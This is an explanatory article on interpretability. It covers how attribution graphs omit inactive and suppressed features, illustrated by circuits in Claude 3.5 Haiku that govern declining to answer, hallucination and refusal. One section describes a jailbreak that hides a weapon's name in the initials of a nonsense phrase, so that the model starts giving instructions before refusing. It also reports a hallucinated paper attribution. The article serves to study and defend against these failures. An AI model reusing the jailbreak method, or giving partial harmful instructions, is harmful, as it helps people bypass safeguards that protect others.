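# Inactive features and inhibition in attribution graphs: explaining why a language model did not do something

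## What an attribution graph records and why silent features drop out

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model took to produce a particular output from a particular prompt. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in understandable terms. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed its present form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Most nodes stand for a concept that was active inside the model while it processed the prompt. Each arrow has a number showing how strongly one node increased or decreased another's activity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

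Attribution graphs are well suited to explaining what a model did, but they can miss why it did not do something, such as refuse a dangerous request or admit ignorance instead of making up an answer. Because of how the graph is computed, a unit whose value is zero on the prompt gets no node, even if that zero decided the outcome.

### Features and transcoders

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The models discussed here are transformers, which stack two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within a position using many simple units called neurons. Both kinds read from and write to the residual stream,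 a vector at each position that is passed from layer to layer.

Neurons make poor units of explanation because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse dictionary, to re-express the model's activity in a much larger set of units called features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. A feature fires on few inputs, and those inputs often share a recognisable concept. People label the feature by reading the text snippets on which it fires most strongly.

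Attribution graphs use a transcoder, a type of dictionary that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that its features can replace the layer's neurons. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, note that such dictionaries often have at least 32 times as many features as input dimensions. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

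Whether a feature fires depends on a sum and a threshold. The feature multiplies the residual stream by its own set of weights and adds up the result, which gives its pre-activation, *h*. Its activation, *a*, then follows from a rule known as JumpReLU:

*a* = *h* if *h* exceeds the feature's threshold, and *a* = 0 otherwise.

Feature activations are never negative. A feature's activation is zero whether its pre-activation is −4, −400, or slightly above zero but below the threshold.

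The transcoder's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so most features are inactive most of the time. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. Most of the other 99.999% have nothing to do with the prompt, and the graphs would be unreadable if they included them.

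### From the replacement model to the graph

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder yields what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model, which only roughly copies the original. On a small 18-layer research model, the best version picked the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. The researchers can correct the replacement model for any single prompt. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run, and at every layer and position they add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed. This *local* replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. According to *Circuit Tracing*, its units are the features active somewhere in the prompt, so silent features drop out before the researchers draw any of the graph's arrows.

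The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the active features (one node per feature and position), for the error terms and for the likely outputs. An arrow from a source *s* to a target *t* has the strength

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a*(*s*) is the source's activation and *w*(*s*→*t*) is a weight that gathers every linear route from the source's output to the target's input, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention layers. Tokens and error terms contribute in the same way, with fixed values in place of an activation. Since the method has frozen everything nonlinear between one feature and the next, the contributions simply add up:

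*h*(*t*) = the sum of *A*(*s*→*t*) over all sources *s*.

A feature's pre-activation is thus the total of its incoming arrows, and anyone can read off which sources raised it and which lowered it.

When *a*(*s*) is zero, every arrow out of *s* is zero, whatever the weights, so a silent feature affects nothing downstream on this prompt. A node with no outgoing arrows cannot help explain the output, so the method omits it. But a silent feature still has a pre-activation, which can be broken down into contributions from identifiable sources. The graph leaves these out because the method never computes arrows into a feature that did not fire.

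A raw graph can still have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues then prune it. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output. To measure influence, they take the absolute value of each arrow, rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up the strength of all the paths from a node to the outputs. By default they keep the top-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and a further cut leaves about one arrow in 500.

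Because pruning uses absolute values, it treats an inhibitory arrow the same as an excitatory one of equal size. But it removes any node without a path to an output, and a suppressor (an active feature with a negative arrow into another feature) can easily lack one. If a suppressor's only effect on the prompt is to keep another feature at zero, that feature has no node, so the graph omits the arrow between them and the suppressor's influence score is zero.

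### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a chat model which sport a famous athlete plays, and the model answers correctly. The numbers below are invented, but the circuit resembles one that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

The model has a "can't answer" feature that makes informative answers less likely. In any conversation with a user, this feature receives +5 from features that detect the chat format, so it is part of a default pathway, a circuit that is on in a class of contexts unless something overrides it. The athlete's name activates a "known entity" feature at a level of 3. That feature has a weight of −3 to "can't answer", so the arrow between them has a strength of 3 × −3 = −9. The weight from "can't answer" to the logit of the correct sport is −0.6.

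The pre-activation of "can't answer" is 5 − 9 = −4, so the feature is silent and its effect on the answer's logit is 0 × −0.6 = 0. The graph has no node for it and does not record the −9. If the "known entity" feature does nothing else on this prompt, pruning removes that feature too. The remaining path runs from the athlete's name to the sport to the answer. Every arrow on it is correct, but it does not show that the model was set up to decline or that recognising the name switched this off.

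Removing the "known entity" feature raises the pre-activation of "can't answer" from −4 to 5. Assuming its threshold is lower than 5, the feature fires at 5 and changes the answer's logit by 5 × −0.6 = −3. This is called release, when a feature switches on because something that held it down is gone. A fall of 3 in a logit divides the odds of that token against any other by about 20. If the answer had a probability of 95% beforehand and no other logit moved, its probability would drop to about 49%. The graph might well have left out the feature with the largest effect in the circuit.

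A feature can also be missing from the graph because it receives no input. For example, nothing in the question raises or lowers a feature for French cooking, so its pre-activation is 0 and it stays silent. Such a feature is *undriven*. The "can't answer" feature is instead *suppressed*, because it has the input it needs to fire but other features inhibit it. The table compares these two cases with two other variants, giving every feature the same weight of −0.6 to the answer.

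| Situation | Push up | Push down | Pre-activation | Activation | Effect on the answer's logit | If the suppressor goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed to silence | +5 | −9 | −4 | 0 | 0 | fires at 5; effect becomes −3 |
| Undriven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no suppressor to remove |
| Undriven, with a suppressor active | 0 | −9 | −9 | 0 | 0 | stays silent |
| Suppressed in part | +5 | −3 | 2 | 2 | −1.2 | fires at 5; effect becomes −3 |

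The first three rows look identical in the graph but support different explanations. If "can't answer" was suppressed, the model answered because it recognised the name. If the feature was undriven, nothing was pushing the model to decline, and searching for an inhibitor would be pointless. The pre-activation alone does not distinguish these cases, since the third row has the lowest value in the table, yet removing inhibition there would not activate the feature. Distinguishing them requires knowing the upward and downward pushes separately. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) applies this distinction to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and separates the safety features that an attack suppresses from those it stops driving.

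The last row shows how abrupt the loss is. With an inhibitory input of −3 instead of −9, "can't answer" stays weakly active, so the graph includes a node for it with the inhibitory input attached. If the inhibition is strong enough to silence the feature completely, both the node and the input disappear from the graph. Attribution graphs therefore show partial inhibition better than complete inhibition.

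### The inhibition that graphs do show

Published attribution graphs often contain negative arrows, which record some of the inhibition in a model. For example, the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed, features related to basketball have positive arrows to the basketball logit and negative arrows to the football logit. Features can also inhibit other features. The interactive graph in *Circuit Tracing* shows this when the same model abbreviates the fictional National Digital Analytics Group to NDAG. A feature that promotes "DA" gets its largest input, +0.098, from a feature for the word "digital", and a small negative input, −0.020, from a feature for short acronyms.

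In the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues often found features that activate immediately before a certain token but have strong negative weights to that token. One makes "Austin" less likely when "Austin" is the likely next word. Another makes "rabbit" less likely at the end of a line of verse, but makes the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. The researchers tentatively call them confidence-reduction features and suspect that they regulate how sure the model is of its output. They do not know the features' exact role, or why there are so many of them and only in late layers. These features appear in the graph because they are active and the token they oppose is probable enough to have a node.

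The second condition excludes a lot because the method creates output nodes only for the most likely tokens, stopping once they cover 95% of the probability or number ten. In the cases that *Circuit Tracing* covers, fewer than three tokens were enough to reach 95%. If the correct sport in the worked example has a probability of 96%, it is the only output in the graph. The token "I", which would begin an apology, then has no node, so the graph can't show an arrow to it from any active feature that suppressed it.

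This part of the problem is fairly easy to fix, because the open-source library that Hanna and colleagues describe lets a user choose which outputs to trace back from. A user can therefore investigate why the model preferred the sport to "I" by tracing back from the difference between the two tokens' logits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also suggests tracing back from a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a broad action such as refusing, but notes that little work has done so. Neither option restores the silent features missing from the middle of the circuit. A silent "can't answer" feature contributes nothing to the logit of "I" either, so a graph traced from "I" would omit it too.

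Because the method freezes attention patterns, an attribution graph can show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. If an attention layer ignores a relevant word, the features that depend on that word stay inactive, and the graph doesn't show why. A later update on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, adds a way to decompose attention.

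### How Anthropic describes the limitation

Ameisen and colleagues credit sparsity with much of the method's success, since it cuts tens of millions of candidate features down to a manageable few. They acknowledge that this benefit depends on assuming that only active features take part in the mechanism behind a response, an assumption they reject. A feature's inactivity may be key to the response if other features suppressed it. They give the example of hallucination, where an explanation has to include whatever kept the "can't answer" features off.

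As a partial remedy, a researcher who suspects that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand. This works because an inactive feature's incoming arrows are as well defined as an active feature's. In the worked example, adding the "can't answer" node would show its +5 and −9 inputs, and the researcher could multiply 5 by −0.6 to see how removing the inhibition would affect the answer.

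To add features by hand, the researcher must already suspect the right ones. Ameisen and colleagues count exploration without a prior hypothesis among the main benefits of their method, and adding features by hand gives up some of that benefit. This seems a serious loss, because Lindsey and colleagues report that many of the mechanisms they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku surprised them, and inhibitory mechanisms are not obviously easier to guess than others.

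Adding every silent feature to the graph is impractical. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of features the graph traces back from, and for the Haiku transcoder the full set is more than 100,000 times larger than the active set on a typical token. Even with unlimited computing power, the researcher would still need a way to pick out the few features that matter from millions below threshold, most with nothing driving them. Ameisen and colleagues want to find the features that could have been "counterfactually active", meaning those that are silent on this prompt but would fire under some specified change. They suggest comparing matched prompts or looking for features "one ablation away" from firing (an ablation sets a chosen feature to zero), and they warn that prompt-independent weights have a similar problem.

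The general checks on attribution graphs provide little reassurance about silent features. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph and measured how the features downstream of it changed. The influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features agreed fairly well with the measured effect, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But the test divides each change by the downstream feature's original activation, which is zero for a silent feature, so it can't measure a silent feature switching on when a feature that inhibits it is removed. The researchers mention that components inactive at the start could switch on during such a test and dampen the ablation's effect.

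Later tools follow the same rule. The Python library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effects of "each non-zero transcoder feature", error terms and input tokens, according to its PyPI page. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to a model that handles both images and text. It also uses only active features as nodes and multiplies activation by weight to get the arrows. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, reproduced and extended the original work. They compare attribution graphs to "execution traces", which are logs of the steps a program ran. By the time they wrote, users of the public website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs.

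## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether it can answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a real counterpart to the worked example's "can't answer" feature while studying hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up false information. They used an invented-sounding name, Michael Batkin, that Claude 3.5 Haiku has no information about. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside a conversation, the model continues with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. Training on ordinary text rewards this kind of guess because sentences that start this way nearly always name a sport. But when a user in a conversation asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it has no definitive record of him. Anthropic trains the model to avoid guessing when it acts as an assistant, so the researchers looked for the circuit that stops the guess.

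### The question about Michael Batkin

Lindsey and colleagues traced a graph back from the first token of the apology and found two competing pathways. In one, features related to sports activate features that promote naming a sport. In the other, which outweighs the first, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. In other text, the "can't answer" features fire where an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it has too little information.

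The "can't answer" features receive positive input directly from features that fire on almost any conversation between a human and an assistant. Since this input doesn't depend on what the user asked, Lindsey and colleagues infer that the "can't answer" features are on by default in every conversation. If so, the model guessed when given the bare sentence about Batkin because the sentence lacked the conversational format that activates these features.

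A group of "unknown name" features also provides positive input. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate this group. Famous people have first names too, so the model seems to have a second default of treating any name as unfamiliar unless something overrides it.

All these features are active on the Batkin prompt, so an ordinary attribution graph shows them. When the model does answer a question, some of them are inactive, and the graph leaves them out.

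### The same question about Michael Jordan

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "Basketball". One pathway to that answer starts from features specific to Jordan, and a more general one leads from the word "sport" to naming a sport. The question has the same conversational format as before, so the default input to "can't answer" should still be present. Yet the model doesn't decline to answer, and a standard graph doesn't show why, because it has no nodes for inactive features.

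The researchers already knew which silent features to look for, because they had seen them fire on the Batkin prompt. Comparing two closely matched inputs that lead to different behaviour is called using a contrast pair. Here it involved these steps:

1. Choose two prompts that are nearly identical but get different kinds of response. The two questions have the same wording, the same request for a one-word answer and even the same first name.
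2. Keep the features that are active on at least one of the two prompts, and ignore the rest.
3. Trace a graph for the prompt on which the behaviour occurs, and label the features that produce it. On the Batkin prompt, these were the "can't answer" features.
4. Check the same features on the other prompt. On the Jordan prompt, every "can't answer" feature was either silent or more weakly active.
5. Work out the inputs to those features on the second prompt, including the silent ones, and look for negative arrows.
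6. Raise or lower the suspected suppressors and see whether the output changes as expected.

The second step makes the search manageable. At 235 active features per token, two 20-token prompts have at most 9,400 active features between them, out of 30 million in the transcoder. The step also defines "counterfactually active" precisely, as inactive when the name is Jordan but active when it is changed to Batkin.

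On the Jordan prompt, features specific to Michael Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which were the source of the negative arrows. "Known entity" features represent familiar people and things, and "known answer" features represent questions that the model can answer. They counter both defaults by inhibiting "can't answer" directly and suppressing the "unknown name" features that would otherwise support it. The conversational format still pushes "can't answer" to fire, so the feature is inactive because it is suppressed, not merely because it lacks excitatory input.

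### Testing the circuit

If "known answer" features switch off the default, activating them artificially on the Batkin prompt should produce a guess. When Lindsey and colleagues tried this, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they instead inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The researchers regard changes in the output as the most important evidence, because their intervention method guarantees that some of the effects on other features will match the graph.

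Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline. Lindsey and colleagues describe this result as unexpected, though it may be because the features for Jordan were still inhibiting "can't answer". They also had to use interventions that were quite strong compared with the features' activations on the original prompts. They conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

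Testing a suppressor can also do more than remove its inhibition. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues inhibit a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which is lower than it could go naturally. If they did the same on the Jordan prompt, they removed the inhibition and also pushed "can't answer" up. In the earlier worked example, "can't answer" fires at 5 when the "known entity" feature is set to 0. Setting that feature to −3 changes its contribution from −9 to +9, so "can't answer" fires at 14.

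That contribution of +9 could make "can't answer" fire even if nothing in the prompt was driving it. So this kind of intervention can't distinguish a suppressed feature from an undriven one, whereas setting the suppressor to zero can. The best evidence that the Jordan question drives "can't answer" is therefore the positive input from conversation features in the Batkin graph, since that input should be present in any conversation.

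### A made-up answer about Andrej Karpathy

The same circuit helps explain a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. A user asked Haiku to name one paper by the deep learning researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper in the field, but Karpathy did not write it. Once the model had started to answer, this was a reasonable guess. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why it had not declined to answer.

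For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known co-author of theirs. Haiku apologised and said it could not confidently name a paper of his. On this prompt, the "can't answer" features were active, with input from assistant-related features and two features that seem to represent unknown names. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt was active. When the researchers activated them artificially, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features weakened and the model made up an answer. The effect grew as they increased the activation.

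On the Karpathy prompt, by contrast, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They had negative arrows into both the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially inhibited the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the other two groups became more active, and eventually the model declined to answer.

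A weakly active suppressor can be enough to keep its target inactive, because it only has to hold the target's input below the threshold. If the "known entity" feature in the worked example had an activation of 2 instead of 3, the total input to "can't answer" would be 5 − 6 = −1, and "can't answer" would still be inactive. A moderately familiar name can therefore turn off "can't answer" as completely as a very famous one.

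The model seems to have gone wrong because it can recognise Karpathy's name without knowing any of his papers. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows. The model may just make a plausible guess about what it knows, based on who or what the question is about.

The Karpathy case also shows that results from one contrast pair can be reused. The researchers already had a list of possible suppressors from the Jordan prompt and could check whether those features were active on the Karpathy prompt. But the evidence for the circuit comes from a few prompts on one model. Lindsey and colleagues also note that their published cases are successes, and that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

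### Similar features in open models

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already found features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. It used sparse autoencoders, which break down the model's activity at one point in the network into features, rather than transcoders.

Their method is similar to a contrast pair but uses many examples. They asked Gemma to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they calculated a separation score at the last token of the entity's name:

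separation score = share of unknown entities on which the feature fires − share of known entities on which it fires.

Reversing the subtraction gives the score for "known entity" features. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types and chose the highest-ranked, which favours features that work for every type. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the selected "known entity" feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the "unknown entity" feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

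Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these features affect the chat version of the model, using 100 questions about unknown entities. They strengthened a feature by adding its direction to the residual stream, a technique called steering. Steering with the "unknown entity" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, while steering with the "known entity" feature slightly reduced how often it declined. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Because the features came from the base model, before chat training, the researchers suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

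They also found that steering with the "unknown entity" feature made some attention heads attend less to an entity's name, even when the entity was well known. These heads, which are units of an attention layer, retrieve facts about the entity from the position of its name. An attribution graph would miss this effect because it holds attention patterns fixed. If the same thing happens in Haiku, recognising a name may do more than switch off the "can't answer" features.

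The study supports the idea that models represent whether an entity is familiar and that this can affect whether they answer. It gives less support to the idea that they decline by default. The separation scores show when features fire but not what suppresses them, so they have no equivalent of the negative arrows in Haiku's graph. Gemma also seems less inclined to decline. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it leaned towards "Yes". A closer parallel to Haiku's default is the "No" that Gemma models give when asked about concepts injected into their activity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) links this answer to features that injection suppresses.

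### Whether models rely on these features

Later work has confirmed that familiarity is easy to detect inside a model but raised doubts about how much individual features control behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) perfectly separated questions about real and fake entities using the activity of Gemma 2 2B. One feature fired on 88% of the fake entities and none of the real ones, yet amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined. Adding a direction that perfectly separated the two groups made the model fabricate more.

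The results were similar in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a feature that separated known from unknown entities with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but steering with it did not improve the model's choices about when to decline. Ablating 200 features at once raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced correct answers from 8% to zero. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which covers a Polish model, however, reports that steering can suppress declining as easily as induce it.

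Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, suggest that steering can be misleading because a strong intervention may push a feature far beyond its natural range and affect parts of the model that the feature doesn't normally influence. They tested this on the two Gemma 2 2B features that Ferrando and colleagues had published, starting with the "unknown entity" feature. The original steering method still worked, and the model declined 79% of unknown-entity questions, up from 33%. But when Che and Li set the feature at a single token to a high value within its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting it beyond that range at the same token raised the share by 12 points.

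They also swapped natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Without any intervention, the rate of declining was higher for unknown entities than for known ones by 28 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 45 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how much of each model's gap each swap accounted for. The last two rows use a direction calculated from the difference between the model's average activity on known and unknown entities, so they aren't limited to a single feature.

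| What Che and Li swapped | Share of the gap reproduced in known-entity questions | Share of the gap removed from unknown-entity questions |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown entity" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| "Known entity" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the effects in the first two rows was clearly different from zero. The larger effects of the average difference suggest that familiarity influences whether these models answer, but that no single feature accounts for most of that influence. The low figure for removal in Llama doesn't prove that the direction is unused, because other components may carry the same information or compensate for its loss. Inhibition can be missed in the same way. If two suppressors are each strong enough to silence a feature, the feature will stay inactive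 when only one of them is removed.

These findings weaken the evidence from the interventions on Haiku, which were also strong compared with natural activations. They weaken the rest of the evidence less. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on groups of features, which may capture more of the mechanism than a single feature does, and they calculated the negative arrows in their graphs from the features' natural activations. However, those arrows describe the replacement model, which may not work the same way as Haiku. A stronger test would set the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt to their values on the Batkin prompt, then check whether "can't answer" fires and the model declines.

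Work on open models also supports the distinction between recognising a name and knowing the answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examines Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Activity inside even the 1.5-billion-parameter model separates famous from invented names almost perfectly, yet Bielik models write fluent biographies of invented athletes. The signal also gives similar scores to invented people and real but obscure ones, so it measures familiarity rather than existence. It also doesn't predict when the model will invent details about someone famous, as happened with Karpathy. In a separate search for features that predict wrong answers, Ferrando and colleagues found that the best one in an earlier Gemma chat model, Gemma 2B, scored only 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

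### Choosing the second prompt

A contrast pair only works if the researcher knows what to compare. Lindsey and colleagues had good reason to try an unfamiliar name, since developers train chat models to decline when they lack information, and Ferrando and colleagues had already found features for unknown entities. Nothing in a graph of the Jordan answer would have suggested this comparison. A researcher could just as reasonably have compared Jordan with a famous tennis player. Tennis features would have replaced the basketball features, but "can't answer" would probably have been inactive on both prompts, so the second step of the procedure would have discarded it.

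Even a well-chosen pair of prompts differs in more than one way. Changing Batkin to Jordan also activates features for basketball and for Jordan himself, and the researcher has to work out which differences matter. Using many examples, as Ferrando and colleagues did, helps average out these details, but someone still has to decide in advance to sort the examples by familiarity. Software can compare two graphs automatically, but this procedure needs a prompt on which the missing behaviour occurs.

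## Why a refusal did not start: a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to study a jailbreak that got Haiku to start answering a harmful request. Although they had a matched prompt that the model refused, the graphs did not show why the refusal was missing, so they had to work out a likely cause by hand. Unlike the "can't answer" features on the Michael Jordan prompt, the refusal features seem to have lacked the input they needed to fire.

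In the jailbreak, the user gives a nonsense phrase whose initials spell the name of a weapon. The user asks Haiku to put the initials together and immediately explain how to make the weapon, without reasoning step by step. Haiku writes the word and a sentence of partial instructions, then writes "However" and refuses. If the user names the weapon directly, Haiku refuses from the start.

### How Haiku refuses the plain request

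Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I", so Lindsey and colleagues traced a graph back from that token. The weapon's name activates features for weapons. These and the word "make" activate features for making that weapon, which activate features for dangerous weapon requests. The dangerous-request features, together with features for conversations and requests, activate a group of "harmful request" and refusal features, which promote "I".

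Unlike the default "can't answer" pathway, this circuit needs harmful content as well as the conversational format. If one of the earlier steps fails, the refusal features can stay inactive even if nothing inhibits them.

### Before the model writes the word

The graph for the first token of Haiku's response suggests that the model complied without recognising the weapon's name. For each word in the phrase, features for that word combine with features for taking initials to promote one letter in one position. Each letter's features separately raise the logit of the weapon's name. The graph shows no point at which the model combines the letters into a word internally, so nothing activates the weapon features that the refusal circuit starts from.

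The model's spelling mistakes fit this explanation. It almost always gets the first three letters right, but gets the ending wrong about 10% of the time. One group of letter features also fails to promote the correct word. Lindsey and colleagues found this surprising and connected it to the spelling mistakes.

Here the graph does help explain why a refusal did not start. The features that produced the word were active, so the graph can show how the model produced it without representing its meaning.

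### After the model writes the word

Once the word is part of the response, Haiku can read it like any other text, but it still restates the request and begins the instructions. Lindsey and colleagues traced graphs for the next few tokens and found mainly pathways for grammar and for copying earlier text, with no strong pathway towards refusing. They write that the graph "fails to tell us why a refusal circuit didn't activate", and attribute this to the method's general problem with inactive features.

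The researchers then looked for the cause by hand, starting with the features active on the token for the weapon's name. Two seemed related to harmful requests or refusals, but their activations were only about 30% and 10% of the maximum they reached on the plain request. A few others were active earlier in the prompt, but they were either much weaker or less specific. Two of these reached about 2% of their level on the plain request.

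To find out why these features were so weak, the researchers compared the jailbreak with the graph of the plain request, as they had compared Batkin with Jordan. Features for the weapon and for a "how to" request were active in both. On the plain request, features for making the weapon connected those two groups to the refusal features. In the jailbreak, the features for making the weapon were not active on the weapon's name. They became active only when the model restated the request in its own words, at roughly 80% of their level on the plain request.

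Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model had represented the weapon and the request for instructions but had not combined them. Combining them would require attention heads to move information about the request to the token for the weapon's name, and the researchers suspect that this step failed.

### Testing the explanation

To test this, the researchers turned on one of the weapon-making features at the token where it had been inactive, setting it to 10 times the value it reached later in the response. This activated "harmful request" features and could make the model refuse immediately.

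As a control, the researchers activated other early-layer features that respond to the weapon's name in more general contexts. Refusing never became the most likely outcome at any strength they tried. Its probability rose from negligible to 6% at most, although the model sometimes refused before the next sentence. The effect therefore seems to depend on combining the weapon with the intention to make it, not just on more activity related to the weapon.

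The test shows that supplying the missing input can start a refusal, but it doesn't rule out inhibition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature for making the weapon normally contributes +3 to a "harmful request" feature, which activates above 1. If a suppressor contributes −9, the total at the normal input is −6 and the "harmful request" feature stays inactive, but ten times that input raises the total to 21 and activates it. Without a suppressor, both strengths activate it, so only a test at the normal strength could show whether a suppressor is present.

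Missing input is still the simpler explanation. The features that drive the refusal of the plain request were absent under the jailbreak, and Lindsey and colleagues found nothing that suppressed the "harmful request" features. But this conclusion applies to one prompt, and some other jailbreaks increase the inhibition of safety features.

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more automated way to look for internal changes that restore a refusal. Its method, LOCA, uses the first output token to detect refusal. This can fail when a jailbroken response opens with "I", as a refusal often does, but then complies. Haiku's response does the reverse, complying first and refusing a sentence later.

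### Why the refusal came a sentence later

The delayed refusal is more direct evidence that attention matters. In the graph for "However", "harmful request" features combine with features for the start of a new sentence. Another group of refusal features inhibits "However" and promotes "I", which would begin a direct refusal. The graph can show this inhibition because "However" is the output it traces.

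Lindsey and colleagues set the "new sentence" features to zero in two versions of the experiment. When they kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly stopped producing "However" and refused directly. When they let the attention patterns respond to the change, the model kept complying. The "new sentence" features therefore seem to help start the refusal by changing what the model attends to, which the graph leaves out.

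Activating the missing feature produced a refusal only when the researchers let the attention patterns change. Attention thus seems to matter both in the model's failure to combine the weapon with the request and in turning the recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

### A variant that the explanation doesn't cover

A month later, in Anthropic's April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey described a similar prompt that complicates the explanation. It spells the weapon's name with spaces between the letters, and Haiku refuses it. In the graph, the letters activate weapon features, which feed directly into "harmful request" features. But Chen and Lindsey found no features that seemed specific to making the weapon.

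If the refusal doesn't depend on the user asking how to make the weapon, changing "make" to "detect" should have little effect. Haiku still refused after this change, wrongly implying that the user had asked how to create the weapon. The table shows how the response depends on both the spelling and the question.

| How the prompt gives the weapon's name | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
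|---|---|---|
| Plainly | Refuses | Answers |
| As the initials of other words | Starts to comply, then refuses | Answers |
| As letters separated by spaces | Refuses | Refuses |

The weapon features alone can't explain the bottom row. One of them promotes several "harmful request" features, but it is more active on the plain question about detection, which Haiku answers. When Chen and Lindsey traced back from the early "harmful request" features, they mostly reached error nodes, which have no incoming arrows to follow. They speculate that spaced letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse during training, but they found no direct evidence.

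Some refusals therefore do not need the features for making the weapon. The absence of these features explains why the route used on the plain request was inactive, but not why the route used for spaced letters was inactive too. The second route may also have lacked input, but checking this requires knowing what normally activates it.

The researchers originally planned to use the spaced-letter prompt as the comparison for the jailbreak. Its graph contains no features for making the weapon, so it would not have pointed them to those features. The comparison also relies on accurate feature labels. In the same update, Chen and Lindsey show that one feature whose public examples were mostly about making the weapon also fires strongly on usernames and emoji. They had correctly labelled it as a general feature for the weapon only because they had access to more varied examples.

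### Tracing a failure to attend

Testing the explanation fully would require showing why attention heads didn't connect the weapon with the request. Ameisen and colleagues describe other prompts on which fixed attention makes attribution graphs "essentially useless". On a multiple-choice question, for example, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the correct option but not why it attended to that option.

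Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by breaking down attention scores. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions: a query position, which receives information, and a key position, which supplies it. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Leaving aside bias and error terms, each score is a sum over pairs of features:

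score = the sum of *a*(*q*) × *a*(*k*) × *w*(*q*, *k*) over all pairs,

where *a*(*q*) and *a*(*k*) are the activations of a feature at the query position and one at the key position, and *w*(*q*, *k*) is the head's weight for that pair. A positive term draws attention to the key position and a negative term reduces it. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph.

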